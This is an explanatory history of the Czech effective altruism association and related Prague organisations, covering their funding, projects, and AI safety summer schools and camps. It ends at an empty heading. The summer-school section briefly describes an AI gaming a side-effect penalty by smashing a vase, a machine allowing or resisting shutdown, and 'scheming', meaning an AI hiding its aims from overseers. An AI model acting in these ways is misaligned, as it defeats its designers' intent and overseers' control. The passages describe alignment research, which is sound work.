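# Effective Altruism in the Czech Republic and Its Role in Czech AI Safety

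## How the Czech association began, 2016 to 2017

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and acts on them. Its Czech branch began in 2016, when a few people in Prague founded a national association, the Spolek pro efektivní altruismus. Its English name was first the Czech Association for Effective Altruism (CZEA) and later EA Czechia. The association has run conferences, workshops and projects for students, and over the following years it came to prioritise research on the risks of advanced AI. It has links to the Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS) at Charles University, the support organisation Epistea, and the think tank Czech Priorities, all based in Prague.

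### Effective altruists and rationalists

The wider movement began in 2009, and two of its founders, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, told its history in the opening keynote of a 2016 conference in San Francisco. The moral philosopher Peter Singer, in the abstract of a lecture announced in the Centre for Philosophy, Ethics and Religion's *Peter Singer in Prague* (2024), defined it as a social movement that promotes using our resources to maximise good. Much of its appeal rests on the claim that charities differ greatly in impact. According to Effective Altruism Prague's *Efektivni altruismus*, some charities can have 100 times the impact of others for the same donation. If that is right, €10 to the better charity does as much as €1,000 to the worse one, and choosing where to give matters far more than giving a little extra. The Prague organisers apply the same reasoning to careers.

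Effective altruism's usual causes were already established by 2016. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Effective Altruism Global X Berlin 2016* (2016) lists evidence-based development aid, animal advocacy, emerging technologies and career choice as topics of talks planned for that year's conference in Berlin. AI falls under emerging technologies, and many effective altruists consider it an existential risk, meaning one that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. AI safety is the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control.

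The rationalist community overlaps with EA but is distinct from it. Its members gather around the forum LessWrong and study how to reason and decide better, and many of them worry about AI. *Czech's first Meetup Prague* (2014) was posted by someone who knew no other rationalists in the country and promised to sit in a tearoom on Wenceslas Square for at least an hour on 26 September 2014 in case anyone came. One of these early attempts drew nobody. By March 2015 a meetup had drawn five people, all men between 21 and 25, working or studying in mathematics, computing, AI and, in one case, international affairs. *Czechs first meetup in Prague report* says that only two of them knew LessWrong's core writings well. *Rationality meetup in Prague #3* (2015) describes five people meeting about once a week that summer to talk about their lives or give each other presentations on technology, ethics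 and transhumanism. The organisers of LessWrong Prague later counted 10 to 15 regulars and noted a "big overlap" with effective altruism.

### The founding and EAGxPrague

Most information about the association's first two years comes from people who ran it. The fullest account is Jan Kulveit's *Introducing Czech Association for Effective Altruism* (2018), a first-person history on the EA Forum. Kulveit announced it on the forum that March. The association's group page lists Kulveit as organiser and links to the group's history.

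According to Kulveit, members of the Prague LessWrong group set up the association in the second half of 2016 with Radim Lacina from Oxford and Aleš Flídr from the EA group at Harvard. Another co-founder, Daniel Hnyk, appears in Timothy Telleen-Lawton's *Donor Lottery Debrief* (2020) as "Daniel Hynk". A source outside the group, Nikola Petrak's Czech bachelor's thesis on effective altruism, also gives the year as 2016. The statutes (*Stanovy*) of the Spolek pro efektivní altruismus give its purpose as practising effective altruism, research, development and education. The activities they list include research on global priorities, risks and rationality, and advice to donors.

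The first project was a conference, EAGxPrague 2016. An EAGx is an EA conference that a local community runs with support from the Centre for Effective Altruism, on the model of TED and TEDx. Kulveit remembers over 100 participants, and the Czech Association for Effective Altruism put the number at 122 in its draft strategy for 2018. According to the draft, the association grew from three founders to 15 members while organising the event. Kulveit says it grew from about five members to about fifteen as a result of the event. Perhaps a couple of people had joined before the planning got going. Either way, the group at least tripled, adding ten or twelve people. When the association advertised its next conference, in *EAGxPrague 2022* (2022), it credited the first one with having "helped launch the Czech EA community".

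Kulveit concluded that the event's well-known foreign speakers had attracted philanthropists and busy professionals who would have skipped a student gathering. Kulveit also found that the press coverage, including a 30-second spot on national television, explained EA poorly but showed people who had already come across the ideas on their own that a Czech group existed. A trip to the sister conference in Oxford had a larger effect on the association's direction. Kulveit found that online material was often out of date, and talking to people at the centre of the movement turned the Czech group from giving towards research.

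### The argument from Czech wages

The organisers also developed an economic argument for that turn in their strategy for 2017. They started by observing that EA advice is usually written from the viewpoint of someone living in Oxford, London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Popular recommendations there included "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate a large part of the salary, and the Giving What We Can pledge, whose signatories promise to donate at least a tenth of their income.

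Asking people to donate a share of their income raises less money in a country with low pay. Kulveit's example, which he calls extreme, is a philosophy professor in Prague who earns as little as $18,000 a year. A tenth of that is $1,800, while a tenth of a $100,000 salary is $10,000. The organisers therefore gave donating money a low priority.

The same low wages meant that a donor abroad could buy more research, software development or administrative work per dollar in Prague than in London. By Kulveit's figure, a mathematician with a doctorate might do research in Prague for around $15,000 a year. In its draft strategy for 2018, the association wrote that a very good PhD in maths or computer science could earn as little as €800 a month, or €9,600 a year. Public universities charge no tuition, which adds to the supply of skilled people. Prague was also a cheap and easy place to reach for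 events. Venues cost much less than in Berlin or London, many British airports had flights to Prague, and much of Germany lay four or five hours away by road. Kulveit thought even a purely British event would be cheaper to hold in Prague, because the airfare came to less than the difference in venue costs.

The argument is sensible, but it depends on several assumptions. The money has to come from elsewhere, since by the same logic Czechs won't supply it. A cheap researcher in Prague also has to produce about as much as an expensive one in Oxford, despite having fewer colleagues in the field nearby. The philosophy professor is a poor test of earning to give, because people who follow that path choose lucrative work. A programmer or banker in Prague would have been a fairer comparison.

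The argument's weakest assumption seems to be that people stay. A mathematician who costs $15,000 in Prague can move to a city where employers pay several times as much, which changes both halves of the argument. The association faced this problem almost immediately, when its first chairman, Michal Pokorný, left for a job at Google in Zurich. The organisers were aware of the gap. In a reply to a reader of the history, Kulveit mentioned a new project to quantify local priorities, which would probably also try to model whether a person should "stay or move".

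### Two sums about how to run a small group

The 2017 strategy prioritised building the community over direct charitable work. The organisers justified this by comparing two hypothetical groups. One does $50,000 worth of good every year for ten years, while the other does $100,000 worth in 2017 and then collapses. The first group does $500,000 worth of good in total, five times as much as the second.

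The steady group draws level after two of the ten years. Suppose it has the same chance *s* of surviving from each year to the next. Its expected total is then $50,000 × (1 + *s* + *s*² + … + *s*⁹), which passes $100,000 once *s* is a little above one half. So the comparison holds unless the group is more likely than not to fold in any given year. But it can't show that meetups and recruitment are what keep a group alive, which the organisers' argument also required. A year later they repeated the comparison with smaller amounts, CZK 100,000 a year for ten years (roughly $5,000 a year at the time) against CZK 300,000 once. This reduces the advantage to a little over three to one, and the steady group has to last three years to break even.

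They did not want to do only community building, because they feared looking like a society "whose only activity is its own promotion and expansion". Direct projects would bring credibility, new skills and contacts, and information about what works, even when a project failed.

Kulveit's other calculation, which came out of experience, compares ten volunteers who each give 0.1 of a full-time equivalent (FTE), about half a day a week, with seven such volunteers plus one coordinator at 0.3 FTE. Both groups supply 1.0 FTE, but Kulveit judged the first considerably less efficient because more of its time goes on coordination. The history includes no measurement of that overhead, but counting the pairs of people who may need to keep each other informed gives some idea of it. Ten people form 45 pairs and eight form 28, but if everyone in the group of eight simply reports to the coordinator, only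 seven links matter.

The association went further in its draft strategy for 2018, claiming that one full-time person achieves more than ten people who each give a tenth of their time, and that a coordinator needs at least about 0.6 of a full-time job. It was generalising from one good year in one small group, and it had a reason to favour this conclusion because it was asking for money to pay a coordinator.

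### The first projects

The charity-evaluation project Help Effectively (*Pomáhej efektivně*) was partly meant to introduce Czechs to EA. The organisers thought people would be much more receptive to measuring a charity's impact than to existential risk or AI safety, and hoped that those who learned to care about effectiveness would later apply the idea to bigger questions. The project went through the Social Impact Award incubator and received advice from a Big Four consultancy, but it had trouble finding paying customers. Charities rarely had a budget for evaluation, and donors either weren't interested or wanted a ready-made service that the team did not want to provide.

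The underlying problem was a conflict of interest. A charity that asked for an evaluation mostly hoped to hear that its work was good and needed only fine-tuning. By EA standards, the honest advice would often have been to do something quite different, but an evaluator who said so would please neither that client nor the next one. Kulveit came to think that the project could corrupt the reasoning of the people working on it. It also caused a recruitment problem, because newcomers who joined through impact measurement and went straight to work on it might never gain a deeper understanding of EA.

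In January 2018 the association said the project had several customers and planned to keep it going. By March, Kulveit described it as basically frozen. Its team leader had left for Czech Priorities, then a project of the think tank Copenhagen Consensus. Contacts among large foundations and donors remained, as did some organisational practice.

Effective Thesis lasted longer. David Janků's staff profile at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, names him as the founder and leader of Effective Thesis. Students spend months on bachelor's and master's theses mainly to earn a degree. The idea was that if some of them wrote on questions EA researchers cared about, they might produce useful work with little extra effort. The choice of topic can also set the direction of an academic career, and a student looking for a supervisor would introduce the subject to a department that had never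 considered it.

The first version of Effective Thesis was a website with a list of topics for students to pick from. Students were badly placed to choose because, as *Effective Thesis project review* (2018) acknowledges, they had little experience of writing dissertations and no overview of the research landscape. The team moved to individual coaching, with topics fitted to each student.

The association's biggest success of 2017 was a pair of workshops that were not in the original plan. In Oxford, Kulveit had met Duncan Sabien of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley organisation that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. By spring 2017 the two organisations had agreed to hold a workshop near Prague in October. CFAR would do all the teaching, and the Czechs would handle everything else. To work on it, Kulveit set aside an AI safety workshop planned for that summer.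 The October workshop filled so quickly that they added another, and the two had 60 participants in total.

By the organisers' count, at least seven of the 60 (about 12 per cent) were already working on AI safety or changing careers towards AI safety or existential risk. The figure is weak evidence of the workshops' effect, because it combines people who made that choice beforehand with people who made it afterwards, and CFAR's workshops attracted people who were already interested in AI risk. Kulveit thought it was too early to judge.

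Telleen-Lawton, whom CFAR had hired as an instructor for both workshops, wrote in a comment on *Donor lottery details* that the local team found the venue and provided food, lodging, transport and supplies for about 30 participants and 10 staff each time. He said there were minor problems, but the logistics went better than most of the CFAR staff he asked had expected from a first-time team. At least one instructor rated the operations above those of a typical Bay Area workshop.

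Ordinary meetups were less effective. The association held slightly more than one meetup or lecture a month, and people who didn't join a project tended to drift away. Beginners struggled to follow the material that interested experienced members, so the organisers decided to hold separate public and internal meetings in 2018.

### An unpaid chairman and a lottery winner

After Pokorný left for Zurich, Jan Kleňha took over as chairman of what Kulveit calls "a group of nerds" with a basically flat structure. When the group reached about 30 members, it gave up that structure and elected a board. For much of 2017, Kleňha worked about half time for the association, by Kulveit's estimate, and earned almost nothing from it. It looked closer to full time to Telleen-Lawton. In October, Kleňha left for a paid job at Copenhagen Consensus. Kulveit calls the failure to secure enough funding the biggest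 mistake in the association's growth, and says the organisers realised too late that the arrangement could not last.

The rescue came from a donor lottery, in which people pool their donations and a random draw decides who directs the whole pot. Each person's chance of winning equals their share of the pot, so the expected amount they direct doesn't change, but the winner directs enough money to make careful research worthwhile. In the first EA lottery, 18 donors put in $45,650. Telleen-Lawton contributed $5,050, which gave him an 11 per cent chance, and won the draw in January 2017. He still had the money when he taught at the Prague workshops that October.

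Telleen-Lawton decided to pay for a year of full-time leadership, which the association priced at about $20,000. He was impressed that the association could succeed at difficult projects, thought only a lack of money kept it from hiring, and expected it to become much less effective if nobody replaced Kleňha. The sum fits the wage argument, since a donor in California could fund an organisation's management for little more than a Prague professor's salary. *CZEA Strategy and Ultimate Report* (Irena, Kristina and colleagues, 2020), an appeal to donors, still made the same point about the low cost of direct work.

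Telleen-Lawton ended up sending $25,000, because the intermediary handling the transfer charged a lower rate on larger sums. It was the largest donation the association had received. In 2020, he believed that without it the group would have needed at least eight more months to hire anyone. He based this estimate on conversations with Kulveit, so it largely reflects the recipient's own view.

The association split the paid work into two roles, at least temporarily. In a January 2018 update posted to *Donor lottery details*, it described a strategy role of about 15 hours a week and a community role of about 30, covering volunteers, meetups and new members. Kristina Němcová took the community role but was due to go abroad, so the association had three months to find a permanent director.

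## How AI safety became a priority, 2017 to 2021

The lottery money let the association pay someone to carry out its plan for 2018, which included a school for people who wanted to work on AI safety. A year earlier, its main offer to outsiders had been charity evaluation. The organisers had since adopted the wider movement's conclusion that AI risk was a priority, without studying the subject themselves, and then looked for something a small group in Prague could do about it.

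### Borrowed conclusions and a cancelled workshop

The turn towards research began with Kulveit's visit to EAGx Oxford. When a reader later asked how the Czechs had adapted effective altruism to local conditions, Kulveit described a method that helps explain why the visit mattered so much. A group starts with the latest conclusions of central organisations, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy. It then asks which local differences would change those conclusions most, and what it can do better than others. A group in Geneva might choose policy work, for example, because many international organisations have offices there. Finally, the group imagines the whole movement as one company and asks what kind of branch that company would open in its city.

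This method takes the ranking of causes from abroad and leaves only the local response to be worked out. That was reasonable for about fifteen volunteers, who could hardly have redone the work of several research institutes. But it means that the Czech choice of AI safety isn't independent support for the cause, because if people in Oxford had overrated the risk, the Czech group would have repeated their mistake. Kulveit warned that the shortcut requires a good understanding of the original models, including which assumptions most affect their results.

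The organisers hoped that charity evaluation would lead newcomers to AI risk. Help Effectively attracted new people, but Kulveit did not say how many of them moved on to AI. The people the organisers counted as working on AI safety, or moving towards it or other existential risks, had come to the CFAR workshops instead. On that evidence, the people most likely to take up AI safety probably did not need to start with charity evaluation.

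The group's first attempt at an AI event was the workshop planned for summer 2017. The organisers wanted to hold it at a university and bring together two groups of researchers who seldom met. One group worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. The other consisted of academics studying more immediate problems, such as adversarial machine learning, in which small, deliberate changes to an input cause a model to make mistakes.

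The organisers could not find the right academic partner. Several senior researchers were interested, but they were usually too busy with their own grants and research groups. Kulveit's switch to the CFAR workshops looks right in hindsight because the workshops went well. It also suggests that AI safety was not yet a fixed priority in 2017, since the organisers dropped it once a readier partner appeared.

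### The case in the 2018 strategy

The Czech Association for Effective Altruism made its case for AI safety in its strategy for 2018, arguing that research can help people everywhere and that Czech researchers are cheap to employ. Among research topics, it prioritized existential risks, especially AI, because it thought the effort going into them was small compared with the stakes. It wrote that AGI could transform humanity's future more than nuclear energy.

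The claim about research is true in that anyone can use a published result, wherever its author lives, whereas a Czech soup kitchen feeds only people in Czechia. But most research changes very little, and some AI research may make dangerous systems arrive sooner. The first two premises, global reach and low wages, also give little reason to choose AI in particular. They would equally support sending Czech scientists into malaria research, and the association's own example of useful public research was work on tropical diseases.

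Much AI safety research in 2018 was theoretical and needed no laboratory, so salaries made up most of the cost. This made the work less expensive in a low-wage country such as the Czech Republic, but only if the researchers stayed in Prague.

The choice of AI over other research rests mainly on the claim that the field is neglected. Effective altruists usually compare causes by asking how large a problem is, how neglected it is, and how much progress extra work would bring. The association addressed size and neglect, though it gave no figures for how many researchers or how much money the field already had. It said much less about progress. This is a serious gap, because neglect is no reason to work on a problem so hard that twenty more people would make no difference.

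The association's best proposal was a summer school for Czechs and foreigners with general training in mathematics, computer science, philosophy or similar subjects. AI safety was so young that beginners had to teach themselves without textbooks or teachers. A small group could make the field easier to enter, even if it might not solve the alignment problem. Prague's low venue costs mattered more to the plan than its low research costs.

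Community building remained the association's main priority, as in 2017. AGI safety was one of eight areas in the strategy's summary, and the association called the AI school "probably our biggest initiative" in research. It estimated that carrying out all its projects would cost CZK 500,000 (roughly $25,000 at the time) and take three full-time people. It was fairly sure it could fund basic community work, but the AI school would depend on volunteers' time and further money.

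The association's other plans included more rationality workshops, translations of EA books, career information for school-leavers, and prizes for theses on important subjects. It also wanted to explore founding a research institution for existential risk and AI safety, ideally with a university. The planned analysis of local priorities would logically have come before the choice of an AI school, but the association listed both for the same year.

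### The Human-Aligned AI Summer School

The association organised the first Human-Aligned AI Summer School in Prague in August 2018. A participant's summary, *Human-Aligned AI Summer School*, covers about 15 hours of talks. A comment under it describes the event as similar to an academic summer school, with lectures and a structured social programme, and implies that it had university backing. If it did, the organisers had found within a year the backing that the cancelled workshop lacked.

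Several of the talks were about value learning, in which a machine works out what people want from what they do. In one approach, inverse reinforcement learning, a program searches for the reward that would best explain a person's behaviour. This can go wrong when people know they are being watched, since someone who slows down to give a clear demonstration may not value slowness. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats the situation as a two-player game in which both players are scored by the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. This gives the human a reason to teach and the machine a reason to treat human actions as information about the reward. An attempt to switch the machine off also provides such information, so a machine that is unsure of its goal may do better by allowing it.

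Victoria Krakovna taught a session on side effects. Suppose an AI earns a reward for saving a vase that is about to break, and its designers penalise it for any difference from the world in which it did nothing. Since the vase breaks in that world, the AI can save it, collect the reward, and then smash it to escape the penalty. Krakovna's alternative, relative reachability, penalises an AI only for making situations harder to reach than they would have been by default. Saving the vase doesn't do this, so it brings no penalty and the AI has no motive to smash the vase afterwards. How to define the default and whether the method would work for AGI were still open questions.

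The school grew, and a second one followed before 2022. In March 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund awarded Tomáš Gavenčiak, a member of the Czech association, $110,000 to organise the third, according to the fund's *April 2023* (2023). It was planned for four days and 150 participants, or about $730 per person. Privacy Salon's *Human-aligned AI Summer School* lists Charles University's Center for Theoretical Study as the venue for one undated edition. Its organisers also invited researchers from evolutionary biology, behavioural economics and statistical mechanics.

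The fourth school was scheduled for 17 to 20 July 2024. By then the teaching focused more on the large language models behind modern chatbots. It covered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, as well as ways to test models and study their internal workings. The programme still included theory and the question of whom an AI should be aligned to when many people and AI systems interact.

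For the fifth school, on 22 to 25 July 2025, the organisers added more strategy topics. *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025* (2025) lists AI timelines, economic models and gradual disempowerment, the possibility that humans lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over their roles. In late June, the organisers still had places and some money to support participants. They particularly wanted people with a strong technical background who were new to alignment, the same kind of person the association had in mind in 2018.

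Anna Gajdova, Gavenčiak, Vojta Kovařík and Kulveit announced the sixth Human-Aligned AI Summer School, for 13 to 16 July, in *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2026* (May 2026). They promised to check the classical arguments for AI risk against a decade of evidence, including the argument about scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. Other topics included the training that gives current models their character, and the "psychology" of language models. The school's announcements show that Prague has had a lasting place to learn about alignment. They describe the students the organisers wanted but not what earlier students went on to do, so they do not show whether anyone became a researcher because of the school.

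### The AI Safety Camp and the research programme

Unlike the school, which taught people about AI safety, the AI Safety Camp had them work on it. Volunteers ran the first camp in Gran Canaria in April 2018 for €11,572, plus some costs they paid themselves. According to Linda Linsefors and a fellow organiser, most of the volunteers were exhausted afterwards and did not want to lead another camp soon. Some participants took over and organised the second camp with the Czech association, which also received the unspent money.

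The AI Safety Camp scheduled its free Prague event for 4 to 14 October 2018. Participants would first prepare online for seven weeks in groups of three to five. Each team was supposed to publish a paper, a long blog post or a body of code. Suggested subjects included decision theory, human values and policy.

Twenty-one participants later completed the AI Safety Camp's feedback form. They rated the camp as a whole at 4.76 out of 5 and the ten days of research at 4.48. They gave lower ratings to the preparation period, at 3.33, and to the process for generating research topics, at 3.19. Some topics were interesting areas without a question to answer, and one participant wanted every team to write down a research question before anyone joined it. Another had expected more help from senior researchers. A few teams lost members or struggled to work together.

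One participant expected a camp to produce "presentable, but not publishable results", which falls short of the stated aim. Others were happier, and one team proved a theorem. The scores suggest that the event was well run and that people enjoyed it, but they don't measure whether anyone changed career. A month after the Gran Canaria camp, its organisers reported that at least two participants had changed their plans towards AI safety and that one team had won funding to continue. Many of the other participants were already junior researchers or had made up their minds before they came.

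The announcement of the Prague camp also started an argument about who should pay for such events. One commenter liked the camp but objected to using donations that effective altruists had meant for reducing suffering. The commenter argued that public research funders exist, some with schemes for risky projects, and that anyone who thought academia was biased against AI safety should produce good applications it had rejected. Defenders replied that grant applications take a lot of time for a small event, that Open Philanthropy was too large to bother with such small sums, and that the most promising ideas tend to lie outside the mainstream.

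The commenter had the stronger argument on bias, since nobody produced a rejected application and the organisers had found academics in 2017 interested but overworked. The defenders' point about time is more convincing, because even a few weeks of paperwork would use up much of the value of a grant for an event costing about €11,500. Neither side had evidence on whether a camp does more good than another use of the money, which was the question that mattered most to a donor.

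The AI Safety Research Program, which ran from October 2019 to March 2020, was a longer version of the same idea. According to the program's *AISRP 2019*, applicants had to submit a research proposal. Forty-four people applied and the organisers accepted 20, who spent two weeks commenting on one another's ideas online. They then met for five days near Oxford, where they formed six teams and heard talks and got advice from ten senior researchers. The teams spent two weeks finishing their proposals and ten weeks working remotely, then met for an eight-day retreat near Prague. Each team left the retreat with a draft technical report.

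This design dealt with the main weaknesses of the 2018 camp. Participants arrived with a proposal, met experienced researchers before settling on a project, and had months to work on it. The organisers believed that some participants would continue with related research, but they had reason to hope so and published no career figures with their forecast.

### What the association counted as its record

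By 2020, the Czech Association for Effective Altruism no longer presented charity evaluation as part of its work. In its appeal to donors that year, it named six past projects: the summer school, the camp, the research programme, the CFAR workshops, a reunion for CFAR alumni, and Effective Thesis. The list isn't complete, but an organisation asking for money usually mentions the work it is proudest of. The appeal accompanied the association's "Ultimate" Report, a review of its history, projects and thinking about impact.

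The association still described its work as community building, events and incubating new projects, and had not become an AI safety organisation. Extra donations would go mainly to people developing projects, on any subject, that were too new to qualify for their own grants. The first job it had raised money to fill, in 2018, was a coordinator for members and volunteers.

Ordinary members' views are harder to establish. *Ideas for projects on EA Hackathon*, an undated list from the Czech Association for Effective Altruism that dates from July 2019 or later, includes a proposal for an annual survey of the Czech community to complement the international EA Survey, so apparently no such survey existed yet. It also includes a standard feedback form, because the association could not compare results between events. The evidence for how highly AI safety ranked therefore comes from strategies, projects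 and staffing, which reflect the choices of a few organisers and their funders. Members who cared more about animals or global poverty would leave little trace in this evidence.

### Czech Priorities

Kleňha, the chairman who left in October 2017, instead took a job launching Czech Priorities for the Copenhagen Consensus Center, a think tank headed by Bjørn Lomborg that asks economists to rank policies by costs and benefits. The center had run national projects in countries such as Haiti and Bangladesh and wanted to try one in a developed country. A Czech philanthropist who lived on the same Prague street as Lomborg had promised a fifth of the budget, and Kleňha set out to raise the remaining $2 million.

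The plan was to collect more than 1,000 policy ideas, analyse about 70 of them over two years, and publish a costed list of priorities so that voters and politicians could see, for instance, how many korunas of benefit an extra koruna for preschools might bring. Kleňha thought the country suited the experiment because it was small, had a budget surplus, and had a prime minister who claimed to like data. The project ran separately from the association and did not present itself as part of effective altruism.

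Kleňha at first decided to seek only money that would not otherwise go to AI safety, to promoting effective altruism or to projects in poor countries, where a donation would probably achieve more. This gave AI safety priority over Kleňha's own project, Czech Priorities, for EA funding. Four months into the job, Kleňha was less sure, because Czech Priorities might itself be among the best things for effective altruists to fund if its method spread to other countries.

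A reader objected that the Copenhagen Consensus seemed to ignore unlikely but extreme events, which are central to the case for work on AI. Kleňha expected the 1,000 ideas to include measures against existential risks, but could not promise that any would reach the final list. The think tank's discount rates made that less likely. At 3 per cent a year, a benefit a century away counts for about 5 per cent of its size, and at 5 per cent a year, for less than 1 per cent. Another reader defended the lower rate, arguing that people will be richer in future and an extra dollar will matter less to them. This argument applies to money, but is a poor reason to discount deaths. Kleňha also gave AI safety as an example of a subject controversial enough to expose the whole project to ridicule, though no such proposal was expected.

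Czech Priorities later became known for forecasting as well. Its OPTIONS forecasting tournament was a search for the country's best forecasters, who would then advise the government in crises and other uncertain situations. A co-founder of the association helped to organise it in 2020 and 2021. Participants in such tournaments give probabilities for future events, and organisers score them once the outcomes are known. One common score is the squared error, where lower is better. If an event happens, a forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 and a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25. Scoring forecasts over many questions separates good judgement from confidence and luck.

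Kleňha's rule about funding did not last. In July 2022, the EA Infrastructure Fund gave Czech Priorities $276,000 to make forecasting more useful for policy, including on long-term questions, according to Longterm Wiki's *Improving the use of current tools & testing new approaches*. Neither the grant description nor the stated purpose of OPTIONS mentions AI policy, though the long-term questions could well include AI.

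## New organisations for research and support, from 2022

The Czech Association for Effective Altruism held its second conference, EAGxPrague 2022, at Charles University's Faculty of Arts from 13 to 15 May. The first had drawn about 120 people, but the association planned for more than 500 at the second, with sessions on AI alignment and governance, global health, animal welfare and the lessons of COVID. EA conferences cost between $500 and $2,000 per person to run, and EAGx events are at the cheaper end. Even at $500 per person, a conference for 500 people would have cost around $250,000, ten times what the association had budgeted for all its projects in 2018.

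Volunteers from around the world helped to run the conference, but they are poorly suited to year-round work such as running an office, employing researchers or managing other people's grants. During 2022 and 2023, two organisations separate from the association took over much of that work. Epistea provided support and ran events, while the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) did research.

### The Prague Fall Season

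The conference organisers thought it a shame that everyone had come to Prague for only a weekend, so most of them planned twelve weeks of workshops, retreats and shared office space for that autumn, called the Prague Fall Season. Its core was a residency for people who worked remotely, wanted to start a project or had a big decision to make. The organisers offered residents a stipend, a desk, and money for travel and accommodation. Residents worked on subjects including animal welfare, forecasting, pandemic preparedness and AI safety.

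Epistea (2023) counted 25 long-term residents and over 300 international visitors between September and December 2022. In a talk the following year, Irena Kotíková, who led Epistea, listed 27residents who stayed for 9.2 weeks on average, about 150 other visitors, and four CFAR workshops with 137 participants and 19 staff. These groups total 333 people if nobody belonged to two of them, so the 300 visitors probably include many who came for a single workshop. The residents' stays total about 248 weeks, or just under five person-years.

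Attendance roughly matched the organisers' hopes of 30 to 60 extra people on longer stays and a few hundred on short ones. Preparation was rushed because they decided on the season in May and opened it in September, so they had to set up a programme, an organisation and a building at the same time. Kotíková said that one of the three was always being neglected, and that residents had wanted clearer guidance on what the organisers expected of them.

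For 2023, Epistea planned a narrower season on existential risk, rationality and how people form accurate beliefs. It wanted 20 to 30 residents to work in small teams, at least half time for ten weeks, and each finish with a product such as a paper, a course or a workshop. In the call for applications, Epistea (2023) argued that the rationalist community had turned its attention to AI risk and let research on clear thinking slow down, although handling powerful AI well would depend on how well groups can think. That July, Epistea was still looking for money for the residency.

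### Was Prague an EA centre?

In the invitation to the first season, the organisers called Prague a "second-tier EA Hub", smaller than London or the San Francisco Bay Area but probably at least as large as any other in continental Europe. They counted about 20 people working full time in or with organisations they considered high-impact, and about a hundred in the wider EA and rationalist communities. A commenter disagreed, saying that a quick headcount in Berlin had found more than 30 full-time effective altruists.

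Neither side explained whom it had counted. If both counted in the same way, Berlin's community was at least 50% larger than Prague's and the organisers were wrong. Prague's 20 seem to have included people who lived in the city but worked for international organisations, such as the forecasting platform Metaculus.

Another commenter worried about donors paying several cities to attract the same talented people. Bringing these people together may help them, but one city then gains only what another loses. American states waste money in this way when they outbid each other for companies. The commenter suspected that smaller centres mostly draw people from nearby, or people who have no centre of their own, and proposed giving the second group priority for residencies.

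The reply from Prague was that nobody was trying to found a new centre. The city had had an EA coworking space since about 2017, and the community there had focused on its work and done little to advertise itself. Another point in the reply was that having several centres makes the movement less vulnerable to trouble in any one place, for instance if one side in America's culture wars turned against effective altruism.

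That is a good reason to want more than one centre, but it doesn't show that paying people to move between them is worthwhile. A better answer is that the season is temporary, so another city loses very little if a resident goes home after nine weeks. One applicant, who led a small group far from any centre, wanted this kind of temporary stay. To settle the matter, the organisers would have had to find out what each resident would otherwise have done that autumn, which they couldn't learn from attendance figures.

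### Epistea and Fixed Point

Kulveit and a few collaborators founded Epistea in 2019 to study and teach rationality, and that summer they ran an experimental workshop on how groups reason. The pandemic interrupted their plans for more workshops, and most of the original staff moved on. In 2022, Kotíková needed an organisation that could receive money for upcoming projects, so she and Kulveit decided to turn Epistea into an umbrella organisation under her leadership.

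They announced the relaunch in May 2023. According to Epistea's *Announcing a new organization*, Kotíková led four full-time staff and four contractors, who could manage a project's money, book its travel, help with visas and run its events. The team had experience of organising CFAR workshops and EAGxPrague. Several people now had paid jobs using skills that the Czech community had built up largely through volunteering.

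Epistea also ran Fixed Point, the house in Prague's Vinohrady district where the season took place. Epistea's *Announcing the Prague community space* (2023) describes up to 50 desks on five floors, a common room for 60 people, a guesthouse with ten beds, a small gym and a nap room. Between 55 and 60 people used the house at its busiest in 2022. A desk cost €880 a month in 2023, including lunch, though Epistea offered discounts.

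Visitors had paid less in 2022 because the house was subsidised. The move to paid desks came soon after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's charitable foundation had become one of effective altruism's largest funders, and Kotíková mentioned it among the funding opportunities that had encouraged the team to attempt the season. By May 2023, Epistea had no institutional funding, relied on project grants and fees, and was asking visitors to share the cost of the house.

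FTX's collapse probably made money harder to find, but it's unclear whether any FTX money had reached these projects. Epistea said it changed the season based on participants' feedback and its own experience.

The plans Epistea published in 2023 covered the season and the house only until the end of that year, and it is unclear whether either continued. Epistea itself continued, and in 2025 it was the fiscal sponsor of EXP, a week-long June workshop in the Jeseníky mountains planned for about 25 people, with classes on how groups think, and role-playing games for practice.

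### How fiscal sponsorship works

A fiscal sponsor lets a project accept donations without first setting up its own legal entity. One project that used Epistea this way was PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), which applies ideas from the study of living things and societies to AI alignment. Donors to PIBBSS would send money to Epistea, a registered Czech association, which would make the project's payments and keep its accounts for a fee.

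In the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) recommended a grant of $186,000 for PIBBSS, with Epistea as the receiving charity. A hypothetical fee of 5 per cent would give Epistea $9,300 and leave PIBBSS $176,700. At that rate, Epistea would need to handle a large volume of grants to pay one good salary. By 2025 the fund was sending PIBBSS's grants to a separate charity, Principles of Intelligence, so the project no longer needed Epistea to receive them.

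Epistea can look richer than it is because it receives grants for projects it sponsors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Epistea as the receiving charity for $864,000, all of it for sponsored projects: $706,000 for ACS, $128,000 for Live Theory and $30,000 for Amplifying AI Safety. The total included $376,000 in matching pledges, which the funder pays only if other donors give too. ACS's share of these pledges was $306,000. To collect it all, ACS would have to raise $306,000 elsewhere if the funder matched donations one for one, or $102,000 if the funder added three dollars to every outside dollar.

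Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided the money in 2025. He also provided the $243,500 recommended for ACS in 2023 and $229,000 for Epistea's own general support. Epistea and ACS were therefore independent of the association but relied heavily on one donor.

ACS's 2025 recommendation of $706,000 also depended mostly on a few of Tallinn's advisers. Three advisers on the fund's "Freedom" track accounted for $689,000, and the six on the main track for $17,000. The fund's method favours projects that at least one adviser is excited about, so a large grant doesn't mean that most advisers supported it.

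### The Alignment of Complex Systems group

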